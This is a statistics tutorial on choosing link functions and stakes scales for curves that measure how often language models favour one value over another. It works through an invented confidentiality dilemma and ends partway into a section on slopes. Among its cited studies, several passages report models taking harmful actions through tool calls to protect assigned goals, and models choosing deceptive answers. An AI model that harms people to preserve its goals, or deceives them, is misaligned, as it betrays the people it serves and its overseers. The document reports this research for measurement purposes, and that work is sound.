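# Choosing the link function and the stakes scale when fitting language model value trade-off curves

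## What is a value trade-off curve, and what must be decided before fitting one?

A value trade-off curve describes how often a language model puts one value ahead of another as the amount at stake on one side grows. To obtain one, researchers write a dilemma with a number in it, ask the model the same question many times at each of several numbers, and fit a smooth curve to the share of answers that favor one side. People mostly use the curve to find the amount at which the two values count equally in the model's answers, such as how many dollars of harm to a stranger count for as much as one broken promise.

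Toxicologists and psychologists fitted similar curves before language models existed. Toxicologists expose groups of insects to rising doses of a poison and record what share die at each dose. Psychologists show people pairs of lights and record how often they call one of them brighter. *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves* (Zhang, 2025) describes the psychologists' curve, which plots the frequency of a response against the strength of a stimulus, and an economic counterpart, in which the horizontal axis is the attractiveness of an option. Such curves are usually S-shaped. A value trade-off curve for a language model is a version of the economic one. As with the older curves, the data are percentages at a few points along the horizontal axis, and the analyst's assumptions determine the rest of the curve.

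### A graded dilemma

A graded dilemma is one dilemma posed repeatedly while the amount on one side, called the stakes, rises step by step. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) built a simple one in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* They told each model to pick 1, 2 or 3 and collect as many points as possible. Each number was worth that many points, but picking 3 would also bring momentary pain, rated from 1 to 10. They ran the prompt 50 times at each pain level, changing only that level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched from mostly collecting points to mostly avoiding pain once the stated pain passed some level.

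All the arithmetic uses one invented case. A user has told a model a secret, and a third party will lose money unless the model reveals it. The secret stays the same across prompts, and only the loss varies. The model reveals the secret in 20% of its answers when the loss is $100 and in 80% when it is $1,000. On a graph, these results are two dots with nothing between them. The height of each dot is the choice probability, which is the share of answers at a given stake that pick the option whose stakes the researcher varies. Here, that option is revealing the secret to spare the third party the loss.

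### Why the same question gets different answers

Part of the variation is deliberate randomness. At each step a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and then draws one token at random, favouring high scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, write the rule as

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

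where uᵢ is the token's score and τ is the sampling temperature, a setting outside the model's control. Near zero, the top-scoring token almost always wins; at very high temperatures every token becomes about equally likely. If only two answer tokens count, the difference between their scores, the logit margin, settles everything. A margin of 1.39 in favour of breaking the confidence gives 80% at temperature 1, 94% at temperature 0.5 and 67% at temperature 2, so a choice probability means little without its temperature. Nor does a temperature of zero guarantee identical answers. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports some variation between repeats even there; over all its configurations, which had various temperatures, the verdict changed within three repeats on 0 to 7 of 100 scenarios.

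Option order and wording push answers in a consistent direction, so more repeats do not remove their effect. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option's place in the menu can change the value a model attaches to it, but that this affects the model's actual choices only near indifference. This is a problem for fitting a trade-off curve, because the answers near indifference determine the curve's position.

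The usual precaution is to present the options in both orders, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does, but this may not be enough. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) ran 1.35 million trials on twenty moral dilemmas and separately measured bias toward a printed position, toward an answer word, and toward the affirmative verdict, whatever word expresses it. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible bias, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a bias of 0.70 toward the word "no" and 0.21 toward the option printed last. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had almost none of those two biases but had a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, which swapping the order cannot cancel.

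Wording can matter even more. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, added short cues, mostly one sentence long, to moral choices and moved choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 to 2.5 points when they re-ran the unchanged prompts. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares four phrasings of trolley dilemmas, which ask whether to sacrifice one person to save several, and reports effects of 69 to 100 points.

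The first decision is what to average to get the percentage. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, average over paraphrases and swapped options, and point out that averaging probabilities gives a different result from averaging logit margins. For example, two paraphrases with margins of 0 and 4 have probabilities of 50% and 98% at temperature 1, which average 74%. Their average margin is 2, which corresponds to 88%. For the confidence dilemma, we assume a fixed temperature of 1 and choice probabilities averaged over both option orders.

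### The general formula

Nearly all the curves in use have the form

P(x) = F(a + b·g(x))

where x is the stake and P(x) the choice probability. It is easiest to read from the inside out. The function g is the stakes scale. With g(x) = x, stakes enter in their own units, and the curve has a linear axis: going from $100 to $200 is as big a step as going from $1,000 to $1,100. With g(x) = log x it has a log axis, on which equal ratios are equal steps, so that $100 to $200 matches $1,000 to $2,000. (The base of the logarithm changes the value of b and nothing else.) Next, a + b·g(x) is a straight-line score, which can be any number at all. F, the link function, turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1. Many statisticians reserve the word "link" for the reverse step, from probability to score, but the pair is the same.

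Any continuous function that rises steadily from 0 to 1 could serve as F, as Tasdan (2026), in *Evaluation of Circular Logistic Regression Models with Asymmetric Link Functions*, notes. Three are common. Writing s for the score:

| Link | F(s) | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + e^(−s)) | An S whose lower half mirrors its upper half. |
| Probit | Φ(s), the share of a standard normal distribution lying below s | Almost the same S, but it gets close to 0 and 1 sooner. |
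| Complementary log-log | 1 − exp(−e^s) | A lopsided S that leaves 0 slowly and closes on 1 quickly. |

The logistic and probit curves are hard to tell apart by eye. In the lecture notes *Other Choices of Link*, Rodríguez observes that between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 the logistic and probit scores are almost linear functions of each other, so adjusting a and b removes most of the difference. The complementary log-log link is asymmetric, so, unlike with the other two, it matters whether the analyst counts broken confidences or kept ones. *Designs for Generalized Linear Models* (2015) points out that swapping "success" and "failure" leaves the logistic model the same except for a change of sign, but turns the complementary log-log into a different curve, the log-log.

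### The 50% point and the slope

The 50% point is the stake at which the fitted curve passes through one half. For a symmetric link it follows in two lines. Symmetry means F(−s) = 1 − F(s); putting s = 0 gives F(0) = 1 − F(0), so F(0) = 1/2. The curve therefore passes through one half where the score is zero:

a + b·g(x) = 0, so g(x) = −a/b

The value −a/b is the stake at which the model switches if the axis is linear, and the logarithm of that stake if the axis is logarithmic. Keeling and colleagues used this formula, on a linear axis, to find the pain level at which each model switched.

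That formula does not carry over to the complementary log-log link, where a score of zero gives a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The probability is one half when e^s = ln 2, so s = ln(ln 2) ≈ −0.367 and g(x) = (−0.367 − a)/b. Anyone who switches to this link and keeps the old formula will report the 63% point as the 50% point.

Toxicologists call the 50% point the LD50, the dose that kills half the animals. *Oral and Topical Insecticide Response Bioassays and Associated Statistical Analyses* gives two reasons for preferring it to other percentages. The confidence interval is narrowest there, and the curve is steepest, so a small change in dose makes the largest difference. The second reason holds only for symmetric links (the complementary log-log is steepest at 63%). Some dose-response work uses "50%" for the halfway mark between a curve's floor and ceiling. Here it has its absolute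 meaning, 50% on the full scale from 0 to 1, which *Dose-Response Analysis Using R* regards as usually more relevant for yes-or-no responses.

Changing the parameter a shifts the curve along the axis. The slope b is the change in score per unit of g(x), and it sets how abruptly answers switch from one option to the other. In the pain game, the fitted slopes for picking the points-maximising option were −2.79 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and −0.11 for the much smaller LLaMA 3.1-8b. On a logistic curve, the score must change by 2.77 for the probability to fall from 80% to 20%. That takes about one step on the pain scale for Claude and about 25 for LLaMA, although the scale has only ten. Slopes from different links are not directly comparable, because at the 50% point the probability changes at a rate of b/4 per unit of g(x) on a logistic curve and about 0.4b on a probit curve.

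The same two quantities have other names. Huang fits a transition width, which is 1/b, and a horizontal offset. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models when a language model declines to answer a question. It labels the 50% point T50 and describes a steep switch as a low "policy temperature", which is a property of the fitted curve and not the sampling temperature.

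### From the curve to an exchange rate

The simplest exchange rate equates the fixed good on one side of the dilemma with the stake at the curve's 50% point. If the curve for the confidence dilemma passes through one half at $550, then under the fitted model, keeping the confidence is worth as much as sparing a third party a $550 loss. *Cash or Comfort?* (Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, 2025) prices an hour's wait the same way, as the payment at which a model accepts the wait on a user's behalf half the time.

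The phrase "the fitted model treats" matters because choices reflect how a system selects among options as well as what it values. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) warn in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* that an analysis that assumes perfect choice can record decision errors as preferences. For example, a habit of answering "no" moves the 50% point just as valuing confidentiality more would.

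### Two data points fit every curve

The general formula has two unknowns, a and b, and the confidence dilemma supplies two data points, so for any F and g, some a and b will put the curve exactly through both points. With the logistic link, 20% corresponds to a score of −1.386 and 80% to +1.386. On a linear axis, the score rises by 2.773 over $900, so b = 0.00308 per dollar and a = −1.694. The 50% point is 1.694/0.00308 = $550, midway between the two stakes. On a log axis (base 10), the score rises by the same amount as the logarithm of the stakes goes from 2 to 3, so b = 2.773 and a = −6.931. The 50% point is at a logarithm of 2.5, or $316.

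| Link and axis | a | b | 50% point | Probability at $316 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, linear | −1.694 | 0.00308 | $550 | 33% |
| Probit, linear | −1.029 | 0.00187 | $550 | 33% |
| Complementary log-log, linear | −1.720 | 0.00220 | $616 | 30% |
| Logistic, log | −6.931 | 2.773 | $316 | 50% |

All four curves fit the data exactly, so no measure of fit can rank them. The price of a confidence still ranges from $316 to $616, entirely because the curves rest on different assumptions. The choice of which outcome to model also affects the price. If the analyst applies the complementary log-log link on the linear axis to kept confidences instead of broken ones, the 50% point drops from $616 to $484.

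Testing more stakes levels would help with some choices more than others. Suppose the researcher adds a third level at $316 and collects 100 independent answers, which gives a standard error of about five percentage points. That precision is normally enough to distinguish 33% from 50%, and so to choose between the two axes for the logistic curve, but it is far too low to distinguish 33% from 30%. Rodríguez judges that separating the complementary log-log from the other two links by data alone would take extremely large samples.

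## Do a language model's answers follow a logistic curve for any reason?

If the data can rarely identify the link function, an analyst needs another reason to choose one. Language models sample tokens from a softmax, so the probability of choosing one of two answer tokens over the other is exactly a logistic function of the difference between their logits. This doesn't imply that the probability is a logistic function of the stakes. The argument also stops applying when a researcher averages over wordings or the model reasons before it answers.

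### From raw scores to a logistic function

Suppose the model must answer the confidence dilemma with a single letter, A for revealing the secret or B for keeping it. Let z_A and z_B be the raw scores of the two letters and T the sampling temperature. The sampling rule gives

P(A) = exp(z_A/T) / S and P(B) = exp(z_B/T) / S

where S is the same sum over the whole vocabulary in both cases. Dividing one by the other removes S:

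P(B) / P(A) = exp(−(z_A − z_B)/T)

Other tokens also have some probability, so the researcher counts only the answers that consist of A or B. Among those, the share of A is

P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 1 / (1 + P(B)/P(A)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T))

where d = z_A − z_B is the logit margin. The last expression is the logistic function of d/T. The derivation involves no approximation and no assumption about what the model values, and it would hold equally for a choice between two colors.

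Temperature divides the margin, so it changes the steepness of the curve but not the 50% point, where the margin is zero.

The identity does not hold under some sampling methods. Huijben, Kool and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions*, mention methods that restrict the draw to the most probable tokens. If a method keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%, an answer with less than a 5% chance never appears. The measured curve is then logistic in the middle and jumps to 0 and 1 at the ends.

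### How the margin depends on the stakes

For a trade-off curve to be logistic in the stakes, the margin must also be a straight line in g(x), the stakes on the chosen scale. The derivation doesn't show that it is. Any probability strictly between 0 and 1 is the logistic function of some margin, so the derivation is compatible with every curve fitted earlier to the confidence dilemma. The margin grows by a fixed amount for each extra dollar in one of the two logistic curves, and for each tenfold increase in the loss in the other. The complementary log-log curve implies a margin of log(exp(e^s) − 1), where s is that curve's own straight-line score, and this margin bends as the loss rises. A model with that margin would produce an exact complementary log-log curve while sampling its tokens by the usual rule.

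Research on how models encode numbers offers only a hint of an answer. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base compared two lengths, and researchers could recover the difference between them from the model's internal state much more accurately on a log scale than on a linear one. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reconciles this kind of result with earlier findings of linear encoding by describing the internal scale as logarithmic overall but nearly linear over short ranges. Both papers concern how models encode a quantity, and the margin between two values need not follow the same scale.

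Reading the margin itself at several stated amounts would be more direct. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) did something close to this. It gave models a choice between an honest and a deceptive option, set the cost of honesty at amounts from $1,000 to $100,000, and read the probabilities of the two answer letters. The honest option tended to become less probable as its cost rose. This shows the direction of the curve but not its shape.

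### What one study of the margin found

Jaipersaud and Creager studied the margin in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote 14 goals, ranging from avoiding ten minutes offline to preventing a hundred deaths, and 18 harmful acts, ranging from a minor impersonation to leaving someone to die. They paired every goal with every act to create 252 conflicts in which the model could preserve its goal only by doing the harm. In their "logit view", they read the scores of the two answer letters directly, so they didn't need repeated sampling. They averaged each conflict's margin over ten prompts, which combined five phrasings with two option orders.

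They then tried to predict these margins from how much each goal and each harm mattered to the model. They asked it which of two lost goals was worse, and which of two harms was worse, for every pair. A Bradley–Terry model turned the answers into two scales. It gives each item a number, chosen so that the difference between two items' numbers is the log odds of one beating the other. The prediction was

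margin ≈ α + β_G × goal importance − β_H × harm severity

This additive model explained 55.8% of the variation in margins on conflicts left out of the fitting. Goal importance alone explained 23.4%, and harm severity alone explained 30.2%. The additive model did almost as well when the researchers withheld every conflict that involved a given goal or harm. Adding offsets for categories of harm, or a term that let a goal count for more against some harms than others, raised the share of variation explained only to about 59%.

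If the same additivity held in a graded dilemma, replacing the fixed good with a more important one would shift the curve along the axis without changing its slope, which would help when comparing several curves.

It does not show that the margin is a straight line in dollars or lives, because the scales came from the model's own comparisons, not from amounts in the prompts. When Jaipersaud and Creager replaced the scales with a free effect for each goal and each harm, the additive model explained 81.0% of the held-out variation. A good part of what each item contributed was therefore additive but not linear in the scales. The equivalent in a graded dilemma would be a margin that rises with the stakes along a curve.

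The study also tested whether the chosen letter predicts what the model does next. The researchers inserted one letter or the other into the transcript and asked the model to act through a tool call. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the harmful letter and 3% of the time after the letter for refusal. Combining the two gives

P(harmful action) ≈ 0.034 + 0.947 × P(harmful letter)

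so a logistic curve for the letter becomes a slightly compressed one for the action, running from 3% to 98%. Most conflicts revealed little about the middle of that curve, since 62 of the 252 sat near 0% and 135 near 100%.

The results changed much more when the researchers wrote a short fictional scenario around the same choice, which they did for 94 of the conflicts. The new margin was roughly −7.53 plus 1.10 times the old one. Applying that change to the log-axis logistic curve for the confidence dilemma would move the 50% point from $316 to about $93,000. The results also depended on the form of the answer, and the derivation covers only answers given as a letter. In these scenarios, the average probability of the harmful option was 37.5% when the model chose a letter, while the model took the harmful action in 47.8% of its free-text answers and 73.8% of its tool calls.

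### Averaging over wordings

Whether we average margins or probabilities affects the shape of the whole curve as well as single points. Suppose a researcher words the confidence dilemma in two ways. The model switches at about $100 under wording 1 and at about $1,000 under wording 2. Both curves are logistic on the log axis, with a steep slope of 10 per tenfold increase.

| Loss | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Average of the probabilities | Probability from the average margin | Logistic curve through the averages at $100 and $1,000 |
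|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $32 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| $100 | 50% | 0% | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| $178 | 92% | 0% | 46% | 8% | 37% |
| $316 | 99% | 1% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| $562 | 100% | 8% | 54% | 92% | 63% |
| $1,000 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 99% | 75% |
| $3,162 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

The averaged probabilities rise in two steps with a nearly flat stretch between them, a shape no single logistic curve has. The logistic curve in the last column matches the average at three stakes and is off by about ten percentage points at the others. Averaging the margins does give a logistic curve, but it describes neither wording. At $178 that curve gives a probability of 8%, while the model reveals the secret in 46% of its answers across the two wordings.

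Both methods of averaging put the 50% point at $316, where the model is not close to indifferent under either wording. If the researcher adds a third wording that behaves like wording 1, the 50% point moves to $129 when averaging probabilities and to $215 when averaging margins. A price for the confidence would then depend on how many paraphrases of each kind the researcher wrote. It is safer to fit each wording separately and report the spread of the 50% points.

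Averaging over the two option orders already creates a mixture of this kind, so the problem arises even without elaborate paraphrasing. Its severity varies. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes tests of a scenario in which an AI trading agent can use an insider tip. The researchers changed details with no moral weight, such as the company's name, the formatting and the tool names, and collected 300 answers per version from each model. Each class of change by itself shifted the verdicts, though some models refused throughout. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), by contrast, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely changed their clinical decisions when researchers paraphrased the phrases that carried the values. Their answers flipped much more often only when the researchers reversed the patient's wishes.

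With many wordings, the steps blur into a smooth curve. A common assumption is that each wording adds its own offset to the score, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation v. The effect is easiest to derive for the probit link. For a wording with offset e, the probability Φ(s + e) is the chance that a standard normal variable Z falls below s + e, or equivalently that Z − e falls below s. Over all wordings, Z − e is normal with variance 1 + v². The average curve is therefore

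Φ( s / √(1 + v²) )

which is another probit curve with the same 50% point and a flatter slope. The logistic link has no such exact formula, but dividing the score by √(1 + v²/2.9) comes close.

In the confidence dilemma, suppose the rates of 20% and 80% are averages over many wordings with v = 2. The averaged curve has a slope of 2.77 per tenfold increase in the loss, and the divisor is 1.54, so each wording has a slope of about 4.3. At $1,000, a typical wording gives a rate of about 89%, compared with the average of 80%. For about a third of wordings, the 50% point differs from the typical one by more than a factor of 2.9. The slope of the averaged curve depends on both how sharply the model switches within each wording and how much the 50% point varies between wordings, and the averaged rates alone are not enough to separate the two.

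*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt wordings as independent random effects with mean zero and requires every variant to keep the same task and answer format. Under these assumptions, adding wordings makes the average more precise but does not make the curve steeper, because the averaging itself flattens the curve.

The more the wordings differ, the less the logistic function contributes to the shape of the average curve. At a temperature near zero, the curve for each wording is a single step, so the average at a given stake is the fraction of wordings that have switched by then. If the switching points follow a normal distribution on the chosen axis, the average is a probit curve, even though the model uses the softmax rule for every token. If their distribution is skewed, the average curve is asymmetric.

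Assuming that the offsets are normally distributed is convenient, but there is little evidence for it. Yuan and colleagues found that paraphrasing overturned deceptive answers much more often than honest ones, which could mean the offsets are skewed. Symmetric offsets would produce the same pattern if the deceptive answers had smaller margins, and they may have, since the models chose honesty about 80% of the time when they answered immediately.

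### Models that reason before answering

When a model writes out its reasoning first, the softmax rule still governs the final letter, but only for the reasoning text, or trace, that the model happened to write. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the overall probability as a sum over traces:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, trace) × P(trace | question)

The first factor is a logistic function of the margin after that trace, so the sum is an average of logistic functions. This is also true when averaging over wordings, except that here the model generates the variation itself. The softmax rule does not require the share of traces that end in "reveal" to follow a logistic curve as the loss grows.

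Evidence suggests that the terms in this average are often close to 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues had models deliberate before reading the letter probabilities. In a sample of traces from Gemma 27B, the model gave its chosen letter a probability above 90%. When the researchers drew new traces for the same scenarios, many deceptive answers became honest. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about which trace the model would write, and little remained by the time it chose a letter.

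Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separated the effect of the reasoning text from that of the model reading it by feeding one model's reasoning to another. The models judged how one sentence relates to another, on items where people disagree. The source of the reasoning explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy and the model that read it explained almost none, so the reasoning text had almost entirely determined the top answer. *MoReBench* (2025) reports a similar influence on moral choices, which could change when researchers gave models an expert's argument for the opposite action.

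How early the answer becomes settled seems to depend on the task. In one of Chen and colleagues' datasets, the first 80% of the reasoning accounted for 38% of the variation in accuracy, and only the full reasoning accounted for nearly all of it. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, found that decisions to refuse or comply with a request settle early. When they kept the first 20% of a trace and sampled eight final responses from that point, the responses agreed about as often as they would if each opening led to the same outcome 94% of the time. A simple classifier could often predict the outcome from the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning. Many of those requests may have been clear-cut, though. Near the 50% point of a graded dilemma, repeated runs give different answers by definition, so if the final letter is nearly certain after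 each trace, the differences must come from the traces.

A researcher with access to the final scores can check which kind of randomness produced a result. Suppose a reasoning model reveals the secret in 80% of runs at $1,000. If every trace ends with a margin of 1.39 in favor of revealing, sampling only the final letter at temperature 0.5 raises the rate to 94%. If instead 80 of 100 traces end nearly certain to reveal the secret and the other 20 nearly certain to keep it, the rate stays at 80%. In the second case, the final scores from one run show only what one trace concluded, so measuring the choice probability takes many complete runs.

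### Older reasons for the standard links

The logistic and probit curves entered the study of choice through random utility theory, long before language models. The theory assumes that each option has a fixed value plus random noise and that the chooser takes the option with the larger total, so the distribution of the noise determines the link function.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone assumed normally distributed noise in the 1920s. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal, so if each noise term has standard deviation v, the probability of choosing A is Φ((V_A − V_B)/(v√2)). This is the probit link. At least one study of language models' exchange rates uses a model of this type.

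The logistic link comes from Gumbel noise, whose distribution function is exp(−e^(−x)). *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) contains the derivation. Suppose A's total is u. B loses if its own total is below u, which has probability exp(−e^(−(u − V_B))). Multiplying by the probability density of A's total at u, and adding up over all u with the substitution t = e^(−u), gives

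P(A) = ∫₀^∞ e^(V_A) exp(−t(e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))) dt = e^(V_A) / (e^(V_A) + e^(V_B))

which is the logistic function of V_A − V_B. Duncan Luce had reached the same formula from an axiom: the ratio of two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is on offer. Daniel McFadden later made the random-utility version a standard tool of economics.

In models of human choice, Gumbel noise is an assumption. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, defend it in the usual way, as an approximation to normal noise with slightly heavier tails that allow for more aberrant choices. They add that if the underlying values also vary, the result is a mixed logit model. Such a model averages logistic curves, as happens when a question is asked in several wordings.

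The Gumbel description is exact for a language model's choice of a single token. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) proves that adding independent Gumbel noise to every token's score and taking the largest total gives the same probabilities as the softmax rule. Some software generates text this way, including the method in *FlashSampling* (2026). Huijben and colleagues show that multiplying the noise by a constant has the same effect as multiplying the temperature by it. The noise comes from a random number generator, so it carries no information about uncertainty or a conflict between two values in the model.

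Asymmetric links have a different origin, in toxicology, where each insect is assumed to have a tolerance and to die if the dose exceeds it. The curve is then the distribution function of the tolerances. For a language model, a tolerance could be the score at which a particular wording or trace switches to revealing the secret. If the tolerances follow a Gumbel distribution, the curve is exp(−e^(−s)), the log-log link. If they follow its mirror image, the curve is 1 − exp(−e^s), the complementary log-log. Both curves are asymmetric because the Gumbel distribution is skewed. Random utility theory subtracts one Gumbel term from another, which cancels the skew, but the tolerance model has only one such term.

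Gumbel distributions arise as the limit for the largest of many independent quantities, and their mirror images for the smallest, which suggests when each asymmetric link would make sense. If the model reveals the secret only when the loss outweighs every one of many separate objections, the tolerance is the largest of many thresholds and the log-log link fits. If any one of many separate reasons is enough, the tolerance is the smallest threshold and the complementary log-log link fits. An analyst who chooses either link for this reason would need evidence that the model's answers depend on objections or reasons in that way.

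### Costly information

Economists have recently offered another explanation for S-shaped curves, one that starts from the cost of paying attention. A chooser would like to switch exactly where the better option changes, but telling similar situations apart takes effort. In Zhang's model, a chooser with response curve p(t) pays in proportion to the average of

p′(t)² / ( p(t)(1 − p(t)) )

over all stimulus levels t, so abrupt changes in the response are expensive. If all levels are equally likely and one option's payoff rises with t, the best curve is either flat or S-shaped. It is not exactly logistic. Zhang simulated choices from such optimal curves and fitted logistic functions with adjustable upper and lower limits. When the reward for a correct answer rose eightfold, the fitted slope about doubled and the share of errors at each extreme fell from 21% to 1%.

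A different cost gives a different curve. Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, start from the standard case, where the cost is Shannon's mutual information, a measure of how much the chooser learns. For two options, with payoffs in units of that cost, the log odds of choosing A are then

log( q / (1 − q) ) + payoff of A − payoff of B

where q is how often the chooser picks A overall. This is a logistic curve, but in the payoff difference, so it has the same gap as the softmax derivation: the payoffs must still be a straight line in the stakes. Bloedel and colleagues go on to derive a broad family of costs with curves of other shapes. The theory therefore gives a general reason to expect an S, and a reason to expect a logistic curve only for someone who already accepts the Shannon cost.

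It is doubtful that either theory describes a language model's answers well. The prompt states the loss exactly, so the language model doesn't need to gather information about it, and a one-token answer takes about the same computation regardless of the stakes. The idea that choosing carefully takes effort fits reasoning models better, since they can write more before a hard choice, but neither theory predicts how the length or content of that reasoning would change with the loss.

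## How much changes when the logistic curve is replaced by another?

Neither the softmax rule nor the theories of choice determine which link a trade-off curve should have, but a wrong choice changes the estimates fairly little when the stakes are well placed. In the confidence dilemma on a log axis, the price of a confidence is $316 under both the logistic and the probit link, about $375 under the complementary log-log and about $267 under its mirror image, the log-log. The estimates differ far more when every tested stake lies on the same side of the 50% point.

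Comparing links makes sense only if the axis stays fixed, because stretching the axis can turn one link into another. Birnbaum (1968) points out in *Some Latent Trait Models* that any rising curve will fit a single exam question if the analyst can choose the scale of ability afterwards. In a graded dilemma, the prompt states the dollar amounts, so once the analyst has chosen to use their logarithms, the link is an assumption that could be false.

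### Logistic and probit curves

For the logistic and probit curves, which nearly coincide after rescaling, Birnbaum quotes a limit on the remaining gap from 1952:

|Φ(x) − Λ(1.7x)| < 0.01 for every x

where Φ is the normal curve and Λ the logistic function. With a factor of 1.7, then, the two probabilities never differ by as much as one percentage point. According to Camilli (1994), in *Origin of the Scaling Constant d = 1.7 in Item Response Theory*, the factor that makes the largest gap as small as possible is 1.702. Other factors do slightly worse: *Normal approximation to logistic distribution* (2010) gives a largest gap of 1.7 points for a factor of 1.6, and 2.2 points for about 1.8, the factor that equalises the variances.

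A gap of one percentage point is relatively larger near zero than near 50%. With the factor of 1.702, the normal curve gives 2.0% where the logistic gives 3.0%. Further out, the gap in points shrinks but the ratio grows, so the logistic gives 0.6% where the normal curve gives 0.13%. This difference matters for anyone using the curve to predict rare choices at stakes well outside the tested range.

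In the confidence dilemma, the two observed rates fix the factor at 1.386/0.842, or about 1.65. Linacre's *The Normal Cumulative Distribution Function* lists the ratio of the two scores as 1.65 when they are matched at a probability of 80%, 1.70 at 88% and 1.80 at 96%. Between $100 and $1,000, the two fitted curves differ by at most 0.4 percentage points. The gap peaks at 1.3 points near $24, where the logistic curve gives 4.3% and the probit 3.0%. At $10, the logistic curve gives 1.5% and the probit 0.6%.

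### Four curves through the same two points

The asymmetric links make a visible difference even between the tested stakes.

| Link | Slope b | At $178 | At $316 | At $562 | 50% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 2.77 | 33% | 50% | 67% | $316 |
| Probit | 1.68 | 34% | 50% | 66% | $316 |
| Complementary log-log | 1.98 | 31% | 45% | 63% | $375 |
| Log-log | 1.98 | 37% | 55% | 69% | $267 |

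The complementary log-log row takes a few lines of algebra. Solving P = 1 − exp(−e^s) for the score gives

s = ln(−ln(1 − P))

which is −1.500 at 20% and 0.476 at 80%. The score therefore rises by 1.976 as the base-10 logarithm of the loss goes from 2 to 3, so b = 1.976 and a = −1.500 − 2 × 1.976 = −5.452. The score at 50% is −0.367, as before, so the logarithm of the loss is

(−0.367 + 5.452) / 1.976 = 2.574

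or about $375.

The asymmetry moves the 50% point up. The score rises by 1.133 between 20% and 50% but only 0.842 between 50% and 80%, so on the log axis the 50% point lies 57% of the way from the 20% point to the 80% point, instead of halfway. Under the log-log link the two distances swap, and the 50% point lies 43% of the way along.

Those percentages are the same for any pair of stakes with rates of 20% and 80%, so the effect in dollars depends on how far apart the two stakes are. If the model had switched more abruptly, with rates of 20% at $200 and 80% at $400, the complementary log-log price would be only 5% higher than the logistic one. If the two stakes differed by a factor of 100, it would be 40% higher.

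Testing losses closer to the 50% point also helps. Suppose the logistic curve for the confidence dilemma is correct, and the researcher tests losses of $226 and $443, at which the model reveals the secret in 40% and 60% of its answers. The complementary log-log curve through those two points has its 50% point at $321, $5 away from the logistic one. When both rates are this close to one half, the choice of link has little effect on the curve between them.

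### When the tested stakes lie on one side

The logistic and probit links agree exactly on $316 because both are symmetric, not because of the factor of 1.7. Under any symmetric link, rates of 20% and 80% have scores of −c and +c, where c depends on the link, and a straight line between them crosses zero at its midpoint. The "cauchit" link, whose score is tan(π(P − ½)), therefore also has its 50% point at $316, even though its tails are far heavier than the logistic ones. *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models* (Koenker and Yoon, 2006) describes this link as a more forgiving choice when a few answers are surprising.

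If the data straddle 50% a little unevenly, the links agree only approximately. With 20% at $100 and 70% at $1,000, the logistic link puts the 50% point at $418 and the probit puts it at $413.

The links no longer agree when all the data fall on one side of the 50% point. Suppose another model reveals the secret less often, in 5% of its answers when the loss is $10 and in 20% when it is $100, and the researcher tests no other losses. Each link again fits both points perfectly.

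| Link | 50% point |
|---|---|
| Cauchit | $190 |
| Complementary log-log | $590 |
| Logistic | $776 |
| Probit | $1,116 |
| Log-log | $2,269 |

The highest price is about twelve times the lowest, and even the logistic and probit prices differ by 44%. On the logistic curve, the score rises by 1.56 between 5% and 20% and by another 1.39 between 20% and 50%, so the second rise is 0.89 times the first. On the probit curve, the rises are 0.80 and 0.84, a ratio of 1.05. The first rise corresponds to a tenfold increase in the loss, ending at $100, so the 50% point is $100 × 10^0.89, or about $780, on the logistic curve and $100 × 10^1.05, or about $1,120, on the probit curve.

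Researchers can easily end up with data like these. In Jaipersaud and Creager's experiment, most conflicts had choice rates near 0% or 100%, and stakes chosen without a pilot run may produce the same pattern. The obvious remedy is to raise or lower the stakes until the choice rates cross 50%, if they ever do. Without a crossing in the data, the 50% point is an extrapolation, and any trade-off estimate based on it should be reported with the range that different links give.

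### Comparing slopes

Both curves describe the same two rates for the confidence dilemma, but the logistic slope is about 65% larger than the probit slope because the two links use different units for the score.

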